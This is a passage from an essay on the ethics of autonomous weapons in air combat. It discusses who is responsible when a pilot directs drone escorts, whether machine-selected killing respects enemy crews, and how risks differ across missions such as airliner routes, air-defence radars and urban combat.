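Armed drones that fly with crewed aircraft seem to avoid the gap, because the responsible person is close by. Enemark, in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, sees advantages in having that person nearby. A short link is harder to jam than a long one, and signals arrive faster than they do by satellite. The few seconds saved could be enough to divert a missile if a civilian suddenly entered the target area.

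Even so, Enemark doubts that being close gives the pilot enough control. As Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall imagined one pilot with up to five drones and compared the pilot to a quarterback calling plays. In a scenario Enemark describes, the software quickly produces a list of targets that includes a civilian aircraft wrongly tagged as a threat, and the pilot misses the mistake in the rush. A pilot who can't keep up may have no choice but to trust the software. Enemark considers this forced trust false because the pilot hasn't found the software trustworthy.

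He adds in his evidence to Parliament that blame must be fair. If an air force blames someone who couldn't understand the software or intervene in time, that person is a scapegoat and the real cause of the mistake remains. By this standard, the pilot's responsibility depends on which decisions he or she had a real chance to make.

If the pilot marks an airliner as hostile after 15 seconds and the display gives no sign of an error, most of the responsibility lies with the people who designed the display, trained the pilot and decided how many aircraft one person should direct. If the pilot gives an area order beside a known airliner route when a track order would have worked, the pilot is largely to blame, even though software chose the target. If the link fails and an escort fires under a default setting that the pilot had no reason to know about, whoever approved the setting is responsible.

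A pilot can therefore deserve more blame for an order given minutes earlier than for approving the shot. This supports part of the argument for delegation, since an early decision can make a person responsible for a later attack. But being responsible for an attack doesn't make it legitimate. The pilot who gave the reckless area order is responsible because that order was wrong.

Enemark also considers whether devices that connect the brain directly to a computer could help pilots keep up, but he advises against them. An enemy might kill a captured pilot who has an implant, fearing that the pilot could still direct a nearby drone. Pilots might also struggle to tell the software's conclusions from their own thoughts, and so no longer think of overriding the software. These devices are speculative, but an ordinary cockpit display can cause a milder form of the second problem if it shows the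 software's guess and the sensor data as a single symbol.

### Respect for the people killed

The crews of enemy fighters are usually lawful targets, so the rules that protect civilians don't protect them. Many people still object to a machine choosing which of them to kill. Peter Asaro, quoted in Kahn (2022), wrote that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life".

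Sparrow's 2016 article tries to explain this intuition. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person, and that an attack must be compatible with a relationship between two people. If a weapon picks its own victim, that relationship seems missing, because nobody has decided that this person should die.

Sparrow acknowledges that this argument depends on the assumption that the machine does the killing. If the weapon is only a tool, the relationship is between the victim and the officer who launched it. The officer may not know who will die, but that is also true of someone who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away. Anyone who accepts cruise missiles can't reject autonomous weapons merely because their victims are anonymous.

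In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025), Wood treats autonomous weapons as tools that people can use to extend their own will, and so keep both control and responsibility. The second premise of the argument for delegation relies on the same idea. But Sparrow points out that the more supporters of that argument praise a machine's ability to make complex decisions, the less it resembles a tool. An air force can't consistently claim both that its software makes better decisions than a pilot and that the software only carries out the pilot's decisions, unless it specifies which decisions it means.

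With a track order, the pilot has decided to attack particular crews, even if they appear only as four symbols on a screen. An area order specifies only a model of aircraft, so the pilot has not chosen which crews to attack. In that respect, the crews who die under it are much like the victims of a mine, a weapon that also makes many people uneasy.

Sparrow has a weaker argument that applies even if the weapon is a tool. He argues that convention partly determines what counts as respectful treatment, as it does with the bodies of the dead. He cites a public opinion survey that found strong hostility to letting robots kill people, and takes it to mean that many people see such killing as treating human beings like vermin. He thinks this is enough to justify a treaty banning autonomous weapons.

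Public opinion is a fragile basis for a ban, because attitudes can change as people get used to a weapon. People who object to "killer robots" may also be imagining a machine that hunts soldiers, and might feel differently about a missile fired at a fighter 30 km away. Even so, if many people feel that a way of killing is disrespectful, an air force has reason to take that seriously, as it does with the treatment of enemy dead.

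Madock rejects all these arguments that autonomous weapons are always wrong because they lack reasons, respect or responsibility. He reasons that a war in which nobody died would have to be permissible, and that autonomous weapons could in theory make one possible. This is a fair objection to a blanket condemnation. If an escort shoots down an uncrewed fighter, there is nobody aboard to disrespect. But the objection doesn't settle whether software may select a crewed fighter as a target.

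### Comparing types of mission

Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons may be able to identify military targets reliably in restricted settings, including air-to-air combat and attacks on air defences. He doubts that they can do so against insurgents or infantry in cities in the foreseeable future. Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, makes a similar distinction in *We Shot the Wrong People*. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, but not in close combat on the ground.

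| Mission | Civilians nearby | Identification | Surrender | What a person can reasonably decide early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against fighters over an empty sea, in open war | Very unlikely | Good if independent cues agree | Mainly by radio | A short area order |
| Against fighters beside an airliner route | Few aircraft, but hundreds of people in each | Harder, especially if few tracks are hostile | Mainly by radio | An attack on particular tracks |
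| Against air-defence radars | Depends on the site | Good for the radar, poor for people near it | Crews may switch off and leave | An attack on a site someone has checked recently |
| Against armed people in a town | Very likely | Poor, because it depends on behaviour | Visible at close range | Limits on where and how to fight, but not whom to shoot |

The sky is emptier than a city street, but a mistake there can kill far more people at once. Suppose an airliner enters the tanker's circle on half of all patrols, and the software mistakes one airliner in 1,000 for a fighter and shoots it down. With 200 people aboard each airliner, a patrol would kill an average of only 0.1 civilians. A commander might consider that proportionate to the value of a tanker, but an air force that flies ten such patrols a day would shoot down an airliner about every 200 days.

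The rule of proportionality applies to each attack separately, so a commander who follows it may never consider that total. Someone has to set a limit for the whole campaign. Over a stretch of sea where an airliner appears on only one patrol in 1,000, the same software would shoot one down about once in a million patrols.

Attacks on air defences raise a different problem, because a weapon like Israel's Harpy, which searches for radar signals, may identify a radar correctly but fail to detect what surrounds it. Horowitz notes that the Harpy would hit a radar whether it stood on a military base or on top of a school. Similarly, Enemark notes that the weapon apparently isn't designed to hold back for people who come near the radar after launch. Limits on time and area reduce this risk but can't remove it. A person can assess a fixed site beforehand and check it again shortly before the attack,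 but nobody knows in advance where a weapon searching for mobile radars will strike.

When civilians are present, even correctly identifying an object may not be enough. For conflicts in which fighters don't wear uniforms, Wood suggests the cautious rule of treating everyone as a civilian until they clearly take part in the fighting, for example by aiming a weapon at friendly soldiers. This would prevent many wrongful attacks, but software that followed it would miss lookouts and people directing mortar fire by phone. Ramos gives the example of a child crouched by a road. The child might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and no one could determine which in an order written the day before.

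People can make targeting mistakes too, as Ramos himself did in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was approaching his platoon. He authorised his men to fire, they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Several sources had agreed and were still wrong, just as a classifier's cues can all fail together. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the evidence, but he would leave the decision to a person.

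Surrender is difficult in all these settings. The law protects combatants who surrender only if they express their intention clearly, which an aircraft traditionally does by waggling its wings. The enemy may not see this beyond visual range, though Wood points out that crews can also surrender over an open radio channel. Software could listen for such a message, but it would have to match the voice to the right aircraft, and jamming might block the call. Sparrow considers surrender beacons, electronic signals showing that a crew had stopped fighting. They would work only if both sides adopted them and trusted each other not to cheat.

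Damage is harder to recognise than surrender. A crippled fighter may look the same on radar as one that can still shoot. Wood replies that the law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them, so it doesn't expect a pilot in a fast jet to notice everything an infantryman would. That standard is fair to the pilot, but an air force partly decides what information will be available when it chooses an aircraft's sensors and rules. It could require an uncrewed escort to fly closer and look before firing at a fighter that has stopped manoeuvring. The escort has no crew to lose, but the tanker's crew would be at risk if the fighter could still shoot.
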